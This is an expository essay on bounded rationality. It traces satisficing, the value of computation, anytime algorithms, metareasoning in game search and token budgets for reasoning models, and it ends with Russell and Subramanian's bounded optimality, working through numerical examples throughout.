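The best threshold is 80. If the seller has an offer of *a*, the next offer beats it with probability (100 − *a*)/100, and then by (100 − *a*)/2 on average, so one more look gains (100 − *a*)²/200 on average. This gain equals the cost of 2 when *a* is 80 and is smaller when *a* is higher. Thresholds of 60 and 90 are equally good, because 90 brings a higher price but 60 saves the same amount on looking, on average.

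In an appendix to the 1955 paper, Simon derived the general rule that the best acceptance price equals the expected value of refusing and continuing to search optimally. This is why 80 is both the best threshold and the net result in the table. His version has a final day instead of a fee for looking. Suppose the seller gets one offer a day from the same range and must accept whatever comes on the last day, which brings 50 on average. The day before, he should refuse anything below 50. Two days before the end, the threshold is 62.5, and three days before, it is about 69.5. A seller may therefore do best to lower his aspirations over time even if he learns nothing new about the market.

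A seller can apply a threshold of 80 as easily as one of 60, but has to know how offers are distributed to arrive at 80. Simon thought a seller without this information would settle for a "more bumbling kind of rationality". The seller would start with a high price, watch the offers and adjust the price until he received an offer he could accept, without calculating any probabilities.

A seller who starts with an aspiration of 90 and lowers it by 10 after each refusal nets about 74 on average, 6 less than the best possible. If offers never exceed 70 and he doesn't know this, he still nets about 43, compared with the 53 he could have made with full information. A seller who sticks to the threshold of 80 in this market never sells.

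### Heuristic search

Around the time of these papers, Simon and Newell, with the programmer Cliff Shaw, were building the Logic Theorist. It proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's treatise on the logical foundations of mathematics. It used rules of thumb to decide where to look instead of trying every possible chain of deductions. Their next program, the General Problem Solver, used means–ends analysis. It compared the present situation with the goal, picked out a difference, and looked for an action that would reduce it. For a traveller who wants to be at the airport, the difference is distance, and driving reduces it. Driving requires being at the car, so getting to the car becomes a new goal.

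In *Artificial intelligence*, Simon (1995) presented both programs as theories of intelligence. He wrote that people use such heuristics to solve problems that are hard even for computers, but give up any guarantee of finding a solution or the best one.

Heuristic search and satisficing often go together, but a heuristic guides where to search, while an aspiration level determines when to stop. The Logic Theorist could stop at the first proof it found because the problem itself set the standard, which any valid proof met. A delivery driver who always goes to the nearest unvisited address uses a heuristic but has no aspiration level. She would be satisficing if she kept trying routes until she found one shorter than 100 kilometres.

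### Substantive and procedural rationality

In *From substantive to procedural rationality* (1976), Simon distinguished two meanings of "rational" that are often conflated. A choice is substantively rational if it is the right one for the chooser's goals in the circumstances, and procedurally rational if it results from appropriate deliberation. For example, the problem of finding the cheapest diet that meets a list of nutritional requirements has a definite answer, and only that answer is substantively rational. Whether the choice is procedurally rational depends on how the chooser searched for a diet.

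A reasonable procedure can lead to substantively irrational choices, as in a simple guessing game. An experimenter shows people a random sequence that is 70% Xs and 30% Os and rewards them for predicting the next symbol. Always guessing X would be right 70% of the time. Most people look for a pattern instead and guess X about 70% of the time and O about 30%. They are right only 58% of the time, because 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. Their guesses are substantively irrational, but looking for a pattern is a reasonable procedure for someone who doesn't know that the sequence is random, though less so after hundreds of failed attempts.

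Simon's main example of a problem that calls for procedural rationality was the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. With 50 cities there are more than 10⁶² possible routes, so no computer can check them all. Simon concluded that a theory of rationality for such problems must be about efficient ways to find good solutions. He was too pessimistic about this problem, since later programs have found provably shortest tours of many thousands of cities by ruling out huge numbers of routes at once. But those programs relied on better procedures, and the difficulty remains for problems that are larger or have less helpful structure.

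Studies of expert chess players, begun by the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot, found that they seldom consider as many as 100 lines of play before moving. They form an aspiration for the position, revise it as they think, and stop when a move seems good enough. In 1955 Simon preferred to classify positions as won, drawn or lost rather than give them numerical scores, because this needs less subtle judgement. That was a good reason for a person to think that way, but a machine that can examine millions of positions has less need to simplify. In 1976 Simon wrote that any strong amateur still played far better than the best program. Programs have since overtaken every human player, largely by examining enormous numbers of positions and scoring each one.

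### Whether satisficing is optimising under another name

Economists have often replied that a satisficer is an optimiser who counts the cost of searching. The house calculation gives them some support, because the best policy there is to stop at the first offer that meets a fixed standard. The best policy also uses an aspiration level in the "secretary problem", in which an employer sees applicants in random order, can only rank them, and must accept or reject each on the spot. To maximise the chance of hiring the best applicant, the employer should reject roughly the first 37% and then take the first who is better than all of those.

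Hansson and Mayer (2013) make a similar argument about search programs in *The Optimality of Satisficing Solutions*, a paper from the late 1980s that they posted decades later. Researchers called a solution optimal if it had the fewest steps, but proving that no shorter one exists can take far too long. If computing time counts as part of a solution's quality, a decent answer found quickly may be the best one available. Hansson and Mayer compare the program's user to a general with two colonels, one who would produce a brilliant plan in three days and another who would produce a riskier plan in three hours. If time is short, the general should choose the second colonel.

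They tested the idea on the Eight Puzzle, in which the player slides numbered tiles into order. The program looked a fixed number of moves ahead, and a second system chose that number to suit a user who cared about both time and the length of the solution. This user was about equally happy with a 20-move solution found in eight minutes, a 68-move solution in six or a 93-move solution in four. The system chose the best number 88.3% of the time. Its worst choices were off by three moves but reduced utility by less than 0.1%. The test shows that a designer can sometimes optimise the trade-off between thinking and acting. The small losses suggest that a rough choice would have been nearly as good.

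In the same paper, Hansson and Mayer argue that an agent cannot guarantee the best result once its own effort counts, and can only aim for high expected utility. To confirm that a solution is the best overall, a program has to examine alternatives, and the time this takes makes the solution worse. Even aiming for high expected utility requires estimates of how the program will perform. Producing them also takes effort, which one could try to optimise in turn, and so on without end. Anyone who proposes to account for the effort of thinking, as I. J. Good did, has to stop this regress somewhere.

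Simon accepted in 1976 that one can formally describe satisficing as optimising with a cost of computation. He thought this changed little, because the hard part is still devising a procedure that someone can carry out. In 1955 he had already argued that people usually don't know the cost of finding further options, and have no weights for comparing it with their other concerns.

The economists' reply also risks being untestable, because an observer who may assume any cost for each look can make almost any stopping point seem optimal. In the house example, an aspiration of 60 would be optimal if each look cost 8, and an aspiration of 90 would be optimal if each look cost 0.5. To test whether someone is optimising, the observer has to measure the cost independently or find a prediction on which the two accounts differ.

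Some studies have found such predictions. Research by Artinger and Gigerenzer, described by Artinger and colleagues, found that almost all the online used-car dealers studied started with a high price and lowered it at fixed intervals until the car sold. A standard economic model in which sellers optimise fitted the average price and the spread of prices across the market. Unlike this aspiration rule, however, the model did not correctly predict how individual prices changed over time. The rule also explains why a dealer may charge different prices for two nearly identical cars: the cheaper one has been on sale for longer.

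This evidence is also relevant to the claim that people behave *as if* they maximised utility. The economist Milton Friedman thought this claim needed only to produce accurate enough predictions. The optimising model may be good enough for someone interested only in average car prices, but it describes poorly how dealers decide. In his Nobel lecture, Simon pointed out that economists who insist that everybody maximises satisfice when they evaluate their own theories.

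The dealers waited less time before cutting prices in areas with more people and more competitors. This suggests that they had adapted their rule to local conditions, but not that they had found the most profitable version. In a laboratory experiment by Andrew Caplin, Mark Dean and Daniel Martin, people searched through options one by one and usually stopped when they found one above a certain value. These results are evidence that people sometimes satisfice, but they do not show that those people chose good aspiration levels.

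### What a designer still has to decide

Russell and Subramanian object that satisficing gives no general prescription for designing an agent. The house example supports them, since every row of the table describes a satisficer, yet the average results range from 48 to 80. The designer of a satisficer still has to choose the initial aspiration, the order of search, and when and by how much to lower the aspiration. Artinger and colleagues acknowledge that few models of satisficing under uncertainty specify how aspirations form or change.

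Simon partly anticipated the problem. He wrote that deciding which of two procedures is more rational usually requires a broader criterion that covers both. In the table, this criterion is the average net result. But once a designer has such a criterion, it determines which aspiration to build in, and the advice to accept something good enough adds little.

The objection is weaker when the standard comes from outside, as with a legal limit, a delivery deadline or a customer's specification. Simon compared satisficing to checking whether a mobilisation plan stays within an economy's workforce and steel-making capacity. A planner can add a minimum payoff to these requirements and stop at the first plan that meets them all. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, machine-learning engineers combine maximising with satisficing when they have no good way to merge several measures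 into one. They may maximise a classifier's accuracy while requiring only that its running time and rate of false alarms stay within set limits.

The economist Reinhard Selten described more precisely how a chooser adjusts its aspirations when it has several goals that it cannot compare. In his theory, the chooser has a separate aspiration for each goal, and a ranking determines which to adjust next. The chooser lowers that aspiration if the options fall short and raises it if there is room for improvement. A programmer could implement this, but someone still has to supply the ranking and the size of each step. Russell and Subramanian are therefore right that satisficing is incomplete as a general standard, though it provides useful methods for particular designs.

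### Known risks and uncertain worlds

Artinger and colleagues argue that the dispute has lasted partly because the two sides study different problems. Under known risk, as in a casino, the chooser knows every option, outcome and probability. Optimising sets the benchmark there, and satisficing can match it only if the aspiration is well chosen. Under what they call uncertainty, nobody can list all the outcomes in advance. Savage gave planning a picnic as an example and thought expected utility theory should not be applied to it. Artinger and colleagues add problems such as chess, where the chooser knows all the rules but the calculation is too long. They argue that a satisficing rule can do better than a more elaborate method both under uncertainty and in problems like chess.

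Their explanation relies on a result from statistics. When a method predicts something from a sample of data, its average squared error has three parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance} + \text{noise}$$

Bias is the error that remains after averaging the method's predictions over many samples. Variance is how much the predictions change from one sample to another, and noise is the error that no method can remove. A complicated method may have little bias but a large variance, because it estimates many quantities from limited data. A simple rule with more bias may therefore have a smaller total error.

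The house seller can also do worse with a threshold calculated from an estimate than with a fixed one. Suppose offers again range from 0 to 100, but the seller has to estimate the upper limit from past sales. If he estimates 115, the calculation gives a threshold of about 94, and he nets about 66 on average. If he estimates 85, his threshold is about 67, and he nets about 77. If the two errors are equally likely, he averages between 71 and 72. A neighbour who always holds out for 70 nets about 78 without estimating the limit.

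The neighbour's success depends on how well 70 suits the market. If offers never exceeded 60, she would never sell. The calculating seller could do better by allowing for his errors and holding out for less, since overestimating the limit is worse for him than underestimating it. But he can't work out how much less without knowing how likely each error is. So a simple aspiration can beat an optimum calculated from poor data, but the argument doesn't show that it usually will. Gigerenzer's research on fast and frugal heuristics, simple rules that use little information, tests when such rules succeed.

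Artinger and colleagues also note that the statistical result assumes repeated samples from a stable population. In the most uncertain situations, where the market itself may change, neither seller can rely on it. Most of the satisficing rules in their survey were tested on predictions with a correct answer, such as whether a customer will buy again, rather than on choices that depend on someone's preferences. Artinger and colleagues do not claim that satisficing is always better under uncertainty. They cite a simulation by Ulrich Witt in which firms that maximised expected profit competed with firms that satisficed and firms that learned from rewards. Which firms survived depended strongly on the starting conditions, and maximising had no general advantage.

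## Counting the cost of thinking

I. J. Good thought that an agent could allow for its own limits and still maximise expected utility. In 1971 he distinguished perfect rationality, which he called Type I, from Type II rationality, "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs". Type II is now more often called metalevel rationality. A Type II agent chooses the best combination of deliberation and action, so it may rightly settle for a worse action if finding a better one would take too long. Unlike a satisficer, which stops when an option meets a set standard, it stops when further thought is no longer worth the time and effort.

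Good applied the idea to chess. A chess program "expands" a position by generating the moves available in it and scoring the results, and a time limit lets it expand only a tiny fraction of the positions it could reach. As Russell and Subramanian interpret Good, a Type II agent carries out whichever sequence of expansions within the limit leads it to choose the best move. This will usually be the move a perfectly rational player would make, but partly by luck, since another minute of search might have led the program to abandon it. Good's rule for deciding which positions to expand was simple and nearly practical, but far from optimal.

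Others reached the idea from the value of information. According to *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012), Matheson pointed out in 1968 that an agent can choose computations by how much they are likely to improve its decision. Expanding a position is then like the hungry monkey's thump on a box, since both take effort and may change the plan. But the thump reveals a new fact, while a computation reveals only what follows from facts the agent already has. A perfectly rational agent would already know what follows, so it would not need to compute it.

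### The value of a computation

The value of a computation is the expected gain from a changed choice minus the cost of the time it takes. Suppose a game program is choosing between two moves. Move A is worth 10. Move B is worth 15 with probability 0.3 and 5 with probability 0.7, which makes 8 on average. If the program has to move now, it plays A and gets 10. If it first works out what B is worth, it can play B when the answer is 15 and A when the answer is 5:

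$$0.3 \times 15 + 0.7 \times 10 = 11.5$$

Thinking raises the expected result from 10 to 11.5, so it pays only if it costs less than 1.5.

The general formula for a computation about a move other than the current favourite is

$$\text{gain} = \sum_{x > \alpha} p(x)\,(x - \alpha)$$

Here α is the value of the favourite, and *p*(*x*) is the probability that the other move turns out to be worth *x*. In the example only *x* = 15 contributes, which gives 0.3 × (15 − 10) = 1.5.

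A computation that cannot change the choice has no value, however much uncertainty it removes. If A is worth more than 9, and B could only be worth 9 or 1, the program should play A without finding out B's value. Thinking about the favourite can also be worthwhile, because it may turn out worse than the runner-up. If A is equally likely to be worth 16 or 4, and B is certainly worth 8, finding out A's value before choosing raises the expected result from 10 to 0.5 × 16 + 0.5 × 8 = 12.

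Which action an agent should think about also depends on its other options. In an example from Hay and colleagues, one action is equally likely to be worth −1.5 or 1.5, and another is equally likely to be worth 0.25 or 1.75. Examining either lowers the agent's utility by 0.2. If the only other action is worth 0, the agent should examine the first, since a good result would beat the second action's average of 1. If the other action is worth 1, the agent should examine the second, because it can take the action worth 1 if the second turns out to be worth only 0.25. Scoring each action separately can't produce this reversal, because the scores wouldn't change with the value of the other action.

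Hay and colleagues also prove that the average number of computations in an ideal deliberation is at most the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation. In the example of moves A and B, perfect information is worth 1.5, so if each computation costs 0.1, the program should carry out no more than 15 on average.

A single deliberation can nevertheless use up more utility than the decision is worth. Suppose one action succeeds half the time, and another succeeds either one time in three or two times in three, with equal probability. The agent can simulate the second action, losing 0.006 in utility each time. Its best policy is to continue until successes and failures differ by two, which takes 3.6 simulations on average. Knowing the true success rate would be worth only 1/12, or about 0.083. But roughly once in 300 decisions, successes and failures are still level after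 14 simulations, which have used up 0.084. The agent should then carry on, because it cannot recover the lost utility and is otherwise in the same position as when it started.

### Answers that improve with time

A program can trade time against quality only if it can return an answer when stopped early. Dean and Boddy (1988), in *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning*, called such programs anytime algorithms. An anytime algorithm returns an answer whenever it is interrupted, and its answers improve predictably the longer it runs. It should also be easy to suspend and resume. Dean and Boddy described the improvement with a performance profile, a curve that plots the answer's utility against computing time.

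Their example is a robot that sorts objects on a conveyor belt. A partition hides the objects until shortly before they reach the end of the belt. The longer the robot analyses its image of an object, the more likely it is to classify the object correctly. Someone behind the partition places objects on the belt at irregular intervals, so the robot sometimes has several to analyse at once.

Suppose two objects will reach the end of the belt together in four seconds. Successive seconds of analysis add 30, 20, 10 and 5 units of expected utility for the first object, and 25, 8, 4 and 2 for the second. If the robot spends each second on the object with the larger next gain, it gives the first object three seconds and the second one second, for a total of 85. Splitting the time equally yields 83. If the classifier needed three seconds to return any result, the robot could classify only one of the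 objects.

Dean and Boddy proved that a version of this rule that also allows for different deadlines can get arbitrarily close to the best schedule when the returns on each object diminish. The rule can fail when returns do not diminish, because a second that adds nothing now may be needed for a large gain later. They also left the time spent on scheduling out of the calculation because they considered it negligible for few objects.

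Horvitz had worked on the same problem under the name of flexible computation. In *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints* (1987), he complained that computer scientists mostly studied how long an algorithm takes to finish, as if an unfinished answer were worthless. He separated the value of a better answer from the loss from waiting for it. In his example, a patient in intensive care is having trouble breathing, and a computer must estimate the probability of a condition before deciding whether to treat it. One method takes random samples and eventually gives a precise estimate. Another considers only the most important connections between symptoms and diseases, so it gives a useful estimate sooner but improves less afterwards. The sampling method is better while the patient is stable, and the quicker method is better if the patient suddenly gets worse.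 Horvitz illustrated this argument with hypothetical curves rather than measured ones.

Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, worked out when such a program should stop. Suppose the value of the answer after *t* seconds is 1 − *e*<sup>−*kt*</sup>, which rises quickly at first and then levels off towards 1, and each second of delay costs *c*. The program should stop when the next moment of thought adds exactly as much as it costs:

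$$k e^{-kt} = c, \qquad \text{so} \qquad t^* = \frac{\ln(k/c)}{k}$$

With *k* = 0.1, and 0.01 seconds spent on calculating the stopping time, their results are as follows.

| Cost per second | Best thinking time | Value of the answer | Cost of the time | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 9.16 seconds | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| 0.08 | 2.23 seconds | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.02 |

A program that still thought for 9.16 seconds after the cost doubled would have a net value of about −0.13. If the cost reached 0.1 per second, the program should act immediately.

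A program can sometimes also spend time planning, to make its later work more efficient. Suppose the value of the answer is 1 − 1/(*Kt*), where *t* is the working time in seconds, and *K* starts at 1 and rises by 1 with each second of planning. If each second of planning or work subtracts 0.001 from that value, Horvitz and Breese's formulas give 9 seconds of planning and 10 of work. If each second subtracts 0.125, they give 1 second of planning and 2 of work.

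These calculations assume that the program has an accurate performance profile. A designer can measure an average profile on past problems, but the current problem may be unusually hard. A program may do better by using its partial answer to decide when to stop. Horvitz and Breese mention a method that calculates upper and lower bounds on a probability and gradually narrows the gap between them. Suppose a doctor should treat an infection whenever its probability exceeds 2%. If the bounds are 5% and 40%, the program can stop, because the doctor should treat the infection at any probability in that range.

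### Choosing what to search in a game

Game-playing programs usually look a fixed number of moves ahead along every line of play. A standard method called alpha-beta skips lines that cannot affect the result, but it searches a hopeless move as deeply as a promising one unless it can rule the move out. Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, treated each step of the search as a decision with its own expected utility. Using the same function to score positions, their program, MGSS*, soundly beat an alpha-beta program at the board game Othello while expanding significantly fewer positions.

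MGSS* generated all the replies to a position in one step. Russell's follow-up, *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control* (1990), lets the program examine one reply at a time. Seeing one strong reply for the opponent may be enough to dismiss a move. The new program, MGSS2, repeats the following steps:

1. It discards positions whose value could not change which move looks best.
2. For each remaining position, it estimates the expected gain from examining more replies, using the formula for the value of a computation.
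3. It carries out the computation with the highest gain after subtracting the cost of the time.
4. When no computation is worth its cost, it plays the move that now looks best.

The estimates in step 2 require probabilities for what the search will find. The program takes these from statistics, collected in advance, on how the scores of Othello positions change when the search looks one move further ahead.

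Russell played MGSS2 against alpha-beta from random starting positions and set the cost of time so that MGSS2 played at least as well as its opponent.

| Alpha-beta's depth | Wins for MGSS2 | Wins for alpha-beta | Positions examined by MGSS2 | Positions examined by alpha-beta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 moves | 8 | 8 | 9,280 | 44,866 |
| 6 moves | 6 | 2 | 76,371 | 4,640,323 |

MGSS2 examined about a fifth as many positions as the shallower search and a sixtieth as many as the deeper one. The results suggest a large saving at similar strength. They do not show that MGSS2 was the stronger player, because a player would win at least six of eight games against an equal opponent about 14% of the time. Russell called the results preliminary, and he counted positions rather than seconds. The saving in time was probably smaller, because MGSS2 has to do some calculus, or look up the results, before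 it examines each position.

Later programs for the board game Go evaluated moves by simulating many games to the end. They often chose which move to simulate next with UCT, a method from the study of bandit problems, in which a gambler must choose among slot machines with unknown payouts. Hay and colleagues argue that the comparison is misleading because a gambler loses money on every pull of a bad machine, while simulating a bad move takes no more computation than simulating a good one. Bandit methods therefore neglect moves that look poor but might turn out well, and they have no rule for when to stop simulating and play. Hay and colleagues' rules, based on the value of computation, did better than bandit methods on single decisions and in Go.

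### The regress

Choosing what to compute is itself a computation, so Type II rationality runs into the endless regress that Hansson and Mayer described. Horvitz noted in 1987 that designers would have to stop it by limiting the effort spent choosing.

Even the first step of the regress can be harder than the original problem. Suppose a program has to choose between two moves and has ten computations that might help. It could run all ten in 3,628,800 orders, and there are many more possible plans if it can stop early or let each result determine what to compute next. On Russell and Subramanian's reading, a Type II agent must find the best deliberation for each decision, but the computation it uses to find it doesn't count. No real machine can do this in general, so Good's standard has the same fault as perfect rationality, except that the impossible task is now choosing how to deliberate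 instead of how to act.

Researchers have responded with approximate ways to choose computations that take little computation themselves. Russell and Wefald used a one-step estimate, which values each computation on the assumption that the program will act right after it. The program then doesn't have to plan whole sequences of computations, but Russell and Wefald showed that the assumption is not true in general.

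The one-step estimate fails when it takes two computations to change the agent's choice. Suppose A is worth 10, and B's worth is the sum of two parts, each equally likely to be 2 or 6. B is worth 8 on average. Finding out one part raises the estimate of B to at most 10, which does not beat A, so each computation on its own has no value. But B is worth 12 if both parts are 6, which happens a quarter of the time. If each computation costs 0.1, the best policy is to examine one part, and then the other only if the first is 6. This gains 0.5 on average, at an average cost of 0.15. An agent that relies on one-step estimates examines neither part and misses this gain.

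Hay and colleagues prove that a program using the one-step rule may stop thinking too early but never too late. Whenever a computation is worth carrying out under the rule, the best policy would also continue, though not necessarily with the same computation.

Another reply is to work out a policy in advance. Suppose an agent can choose an action known to succeed half the time or a second action about which it initially knows nothing. It can simulate the second action repeatedly, but each simulation reduces its utility by 0.001. Hay and colleagues' results imply that it should never run more than 247 simulations. There are only 30,876 combinations of successes and failures within that limit, so a designer can calculate the best decision for each one and store the answers in a table. If the calculation takes an hour and the agent uses the table a million times, the calculation averages 3.6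 milliseconds per decision. Such tables are practical only for small, recurring problems, and the designer has to foresee which problems will recur.

The agent can also learn which computations are worthwhile. Russell thought that one could rarely derive a formula for the value of a computation in a complicated system, but that an agent could learn from how much similar computations had improved its past decisions. The agent then does not have to calculate that value when it acts. But it needs experience with similar problems, and it still has to recognise which problems are similar.

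Each of these replies ends the regress at a rule that the agent follows without checking whether it is the best one. This is a good practical answer, because a simple rule is worth using if it saves more time than it takes. But it does not justify Type II rationality as a standard. Russell and Subramanian point out that there is no reason to think such approximations are optimal in any sense, and they propose judging the agent's whole program instead of each deliberation.

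### How reasoning models allot their thinking

The same problem now arises in everyday use of large language models. Reasoning models write out their reasoning before they answer, and users or developers pay for each token (a word or part of a word). *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) compared runs of such models and found that reasoning accounted for a median of 94.7% of the cost.

Companies often let the customer decide how much a model should think. *Exstill* (2026) describes effort settings that run from none to the maximum. It also describes a router in GPT-5 that sends each request to a faster or a more deliberate model. Raising the effort setting of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash from 25 to 100 increased its average score on eight reasoning tests from 67.1% to 76.3% but used about 2.5 times as many tokens. The higher setting is worthwhile only if about nine more correct answers in a hundred are worth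 the extra tokens. A single setting also doesn't specify how the model should divide its effort between easy and hard questions.

#### Too much thought on easy questions

Models often divide their computation badly between easy and hard questions. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) measured how often a model used far more tokens than a question required. Before further training, the model did so on 98.0% of easy questions and 98.4% of hard ones, so it apparently did not adjust for difficulty. Versions trained to reason in Greek did so on 0.2% to 12% of easy questions.

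*Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) found that models often continue long after they have reasoned enough to answer correctly, and that the extra reasoning is sometimes harmful. In tests that combined text and images, models averaged between 5 and 15 extra utterances, with the lowest average coming from a model trained to predict how difficult a question was. These figures overstate how much reasoning the models could have skipped, because the researchers knew the right answers and the models did not. Some of the extra reasoning may have been sensible checking.

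Like an anytime algorithm, a reasoning model can give an answer whenever it is interrupted. A developer inserts the marker that ends the model's reasoning and asks for an answer, a technique that *Concise-9B* (2026) uses to read off the model's answer at many points. But the harmful cases show that, unlike an anytime algorithm, a reasoning model does not reliably give better answers later than it gave earlier.

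He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not to Think*, agree that models think too long about simple questions and stop too early on harder ones. But they found that the length of the reasoning mattered mainly for questions that a model could solve some of the time. This fits the value of computation, since extra thought gains nothing on a question that the model would answer correctly anyway or could not solve at any length. When they trained models to adjust the length of their reasoning to its effect on each question, accuracy rose by up to 4% and reasoning became 37% shorter.

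#### Putting a price on tokens

Some training methods use the value of computation directly. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) describes one by De Sabbata and colleagues, called Rational Metareasoning. If *x* is the question, *y* the correct answer and *z* a chain of reasoning with *l*(*z*) tokens, the reward for the reasoning is

$$R = \log P(y \mid z, x) - \log P(y \mid x) - \gamma\, l(z)$$

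The first two terms measure how much the reasoning raises the probability of the correct answer, and γ is the penalty per token. Suppose γ is 0.001 and the chain has 500 tokens, so the total penalty is 0.5. If the chain raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.8, the gain is ln 4, or about 1.39, and the reward is 0.89. If it raises the probability from 0.95 to 0.99, the gain is only 0.04, and the reward is −0.46. Models trained this way learned to reason briefly about easy problems and longer about hard ones.

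The formula differs from Good's standard because it uses logarithms. Raising the probability from 0.001 to 0.01 gains 2.3, more than either of the other cases, although the model will still almost always be wrong. Giving credit for partial progress may help during training, but it makes the formula a misleading measure of whether the reasoning was worthwhile for a user.

A fixed penalty per token should in principle lead a model to think longer on some questions than on others, because the gain from thinking differs. The training method can distort this penalty, however. Many developers use a method that samples several answers to each question, subtracts their average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet (2026) explain in *Learning When to Think* that when every sampled answer is correct, the division magnifies small differences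 in length. Suppose two correct answers have rewards of 0.99 and 0.98 because one is slightly longer. After the division, their scores are +1 and −1, the same as for one right answer and one wrong one. The model is then trained as strongly to save a few tokens as to answer correctly. Kassenaar and colleagues therefore left out the division.

A small model with 1.5 billion parameters was then trained to begin each response by choosing one of three modes. The reward for a correct answer depended on the mode and the number of tokens.

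| Tokens used | Minimal thinking | Short | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 1.25 | 1.18 | 1.00 |
| 800 | 1.14 | 1.14 | 1.00 |
| 3,000 | 0 (over the limit of 1,024) | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A wrong answer gets no reward in any mode, so the model should choose a brief mode only when it is likely to answer correctly in that mode. Kassenaar and colleagues also had to stop the model from settling on one mode for everything. If a mode has a slight early advantage, the model chooses it more often, gets more practice with it, and becomes even more likely to choose it. To prevent this, the researchers forced the model to try every mode at first and later adjusted the training to favour correct answers in neglected modes.

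On 500 competition mathematics problems, the trained model used 41% fewer tokens than the original, and its accuracy fell from 79.6% to 78.2%, a loss of about seven problems. On easier school mathematics it used 76% fewer tokens. It was more accurate in the brief modes than in the long mode, which suggests that it used the brief modes for easier problems. An earlier version with two modes failed on a number puzzle whose instances were all about equally hard. Treating them differently had no benefit, so the model used a single mode for all of them.

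#### What shorter reasoning costs

Imposing the same token budget on every question shortens reasoning more but also reduces accuracy more. *StartLux-Decision* (2026) trained models to make decisions and penalised reasoning beyond a set length. A 512-token budget roughly halved reasoning length, but accuracy on pairs of decision problems fell to 52.9%. With no penalty, accuracy was 61.7%, but about a third of responses hit the 4,096-token limit before finishing, compared with about a tenth under a 3,072-token budget.

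Average accuracy can hide that a token budget helps on some problems and hurts on others. For the smallest model, a budget of 2,048 tokens raised accuracy by 2.5 percentage points on problems where it had previously used fewer than 512 tokens, but lowered accuracy by 5.9 points on problems where it had used between 2,048 and 4,095. A developer who tests mostly on easy problems could therefore conclude that the budget is an improvement and discover the loss only when customers bring harder ones.

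Sometimes several questions share one budget, as the objects on Dean and Boddy's conveyor belt share the robot's time. A model that reasons too long about an early question has nothing left for the later ones. In *ROI-Reasoning*, Zhao, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict how much reasoning each problem would need and to decide whether it was worth attempting. They then used reinforcement learning to improve how the models divided a fixed number of tokens among a series of problems. On mathematics problems with tight budgets, the trained models scored up to 417% higher than the best alternative built on the same model. An increase that large is possible only where the alternative scored very low, so it mainly shows how badly a model can do when it starts every problem without considering what it will have left for the rest.

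## Choosing the best program instead of the best action

A developer who trains a reasoning model changes the program that produces all of its thoughts, rather than choosing each thought individually. Russell and Subramanian argue that designers control an agent's program, which then generates both its computations and its actions. They therefore define bounded optimality, their standard of rationality, as a property of programs. A bounded-optimal agent runs the program that performs best on average among all the programs its machine can run.

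### Four standards for a chess program

Chess with a clock shows how this standard differs from the three others that they consider.

| Standard | What has to be best | A chess program that meets it |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect rationality | The action at every instant | Always plays the best move, and uses no time to find it |
| Calculative rationality | The action it eventually chooses | Finds the move that was best when it started thinking, however long that takes |
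| Metalevel rationality | The deliberation and action for each decision | Carries out whichever search within the time limit leads to the best move |
| Bounded optimality | The whole program | Scores more points on average than any other program the computer can run |

No real chess program is perfectly rational, because choosing a move takes time. Many programs, including some that don't use expected utility, are calculatively rational. A program that evaluates an influence diagram will eventually find the decision with the highest expected utility, and a logical planner will eventually find a plan that achieves its goal. AI researchers valued this property because a program that has it can do the right thing in principle. In practice, such a program may be useless. Russell and Subramanian write that a calculatively rational chess program might take 10⁵⁰ times too long, so a move due in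 three minutes would take about 6 × 10⁴⁴ years.

One remedy is to start from such a program and speed it up. Russell and Subramanian suspected that this is a poor way to reach bounded optimality, but admitted they could not prove it. Chess is some evidence against them, since the designers of the first programs to beat the best human players started from exhaustive search, cut it short and made it faster.

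Metalevel rationality leads to a regress, because choosing how to think itself takes thought. It is the same as bounded optimality only when a designer builds an agent to make a single decision in a single situation.

### Functions, programs and machines

The formal definition of bounded optimality distinguishes an agent function, which gives an action for every history of perceptions, from the program that produces those actions on a particular machine *M*. In each time step, the machine receives the latest perception, runs a limited number of the program's instructions, updates its memory and produces an action. If the program has not selected an action by the end of the step, the machine does nothing or repeats its last action.

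Running a program *l* on the machine *M* therefore produces an agent function, written Agent(*l*, *M*). The same program produces different agent functions on a fast machine and a slow one, because its decisions come at different times. An agent function is feasible on *M* if some program produces it there:

$$\text{Feasible}(M) = \{\, f : f = \text{Agent}(l, M) \text{ for some program } l \text{ that } M \text{ can run} \,\}$$

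Feasibility is stricter than computability. A function is computable if some program eventually returns the right outputs, but it is feasible only if those outputs also arrive at the right time. Sorting every letter correctly may be computable, but doing so within a millisecond is not feasible on a machine that needs a second to read a postcode.

Let *U* be the designer's utility function, which scores whole histories. If the designer is unsure which environment the agent will face, the value of an agent function *f* is its average score over a set **E** of environments, weighted by their probabilities:

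$$V(f, \mathbf{E}) = \sum_{E} p(E)\, U(\text{history of } f \text{ in } E)$$

Perfect rationality and bounded optimality maximise this same quantity over different sets:

$$f_{\text{opt}} = \arg\max_{f} V(f, \mathbf{E}) \qquad\qquad l_{\text{opt}} = \arg\max_{l \in \mathcal{L}_M} V(\text{Agent}(l, M), \mathbf{E})$$

"Arg max" means the choice that gives the highest value. The choice on the left is among all agent functions, whether or not any machine could produce them, while the choice on the right is limited to $\mathcal{L}_M$, the set of programs that *M* can run.

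The best agent function for tournament chess takes account of the clock. A program that searches every line to the end would eventually find perfect moves, but it would run out of time before making one, so it does not produce that function. A best program always exists, however, because a machine with finite speed and memory can run only finitely many programs, as Russell (2017) explains in *Defining Intelligence*. A personal computer with eight megabytes of memory, for example, can hold any of 2 to the power 67,108,864 different programs. Few of them play legal chess, but at least one must have the best expected result.

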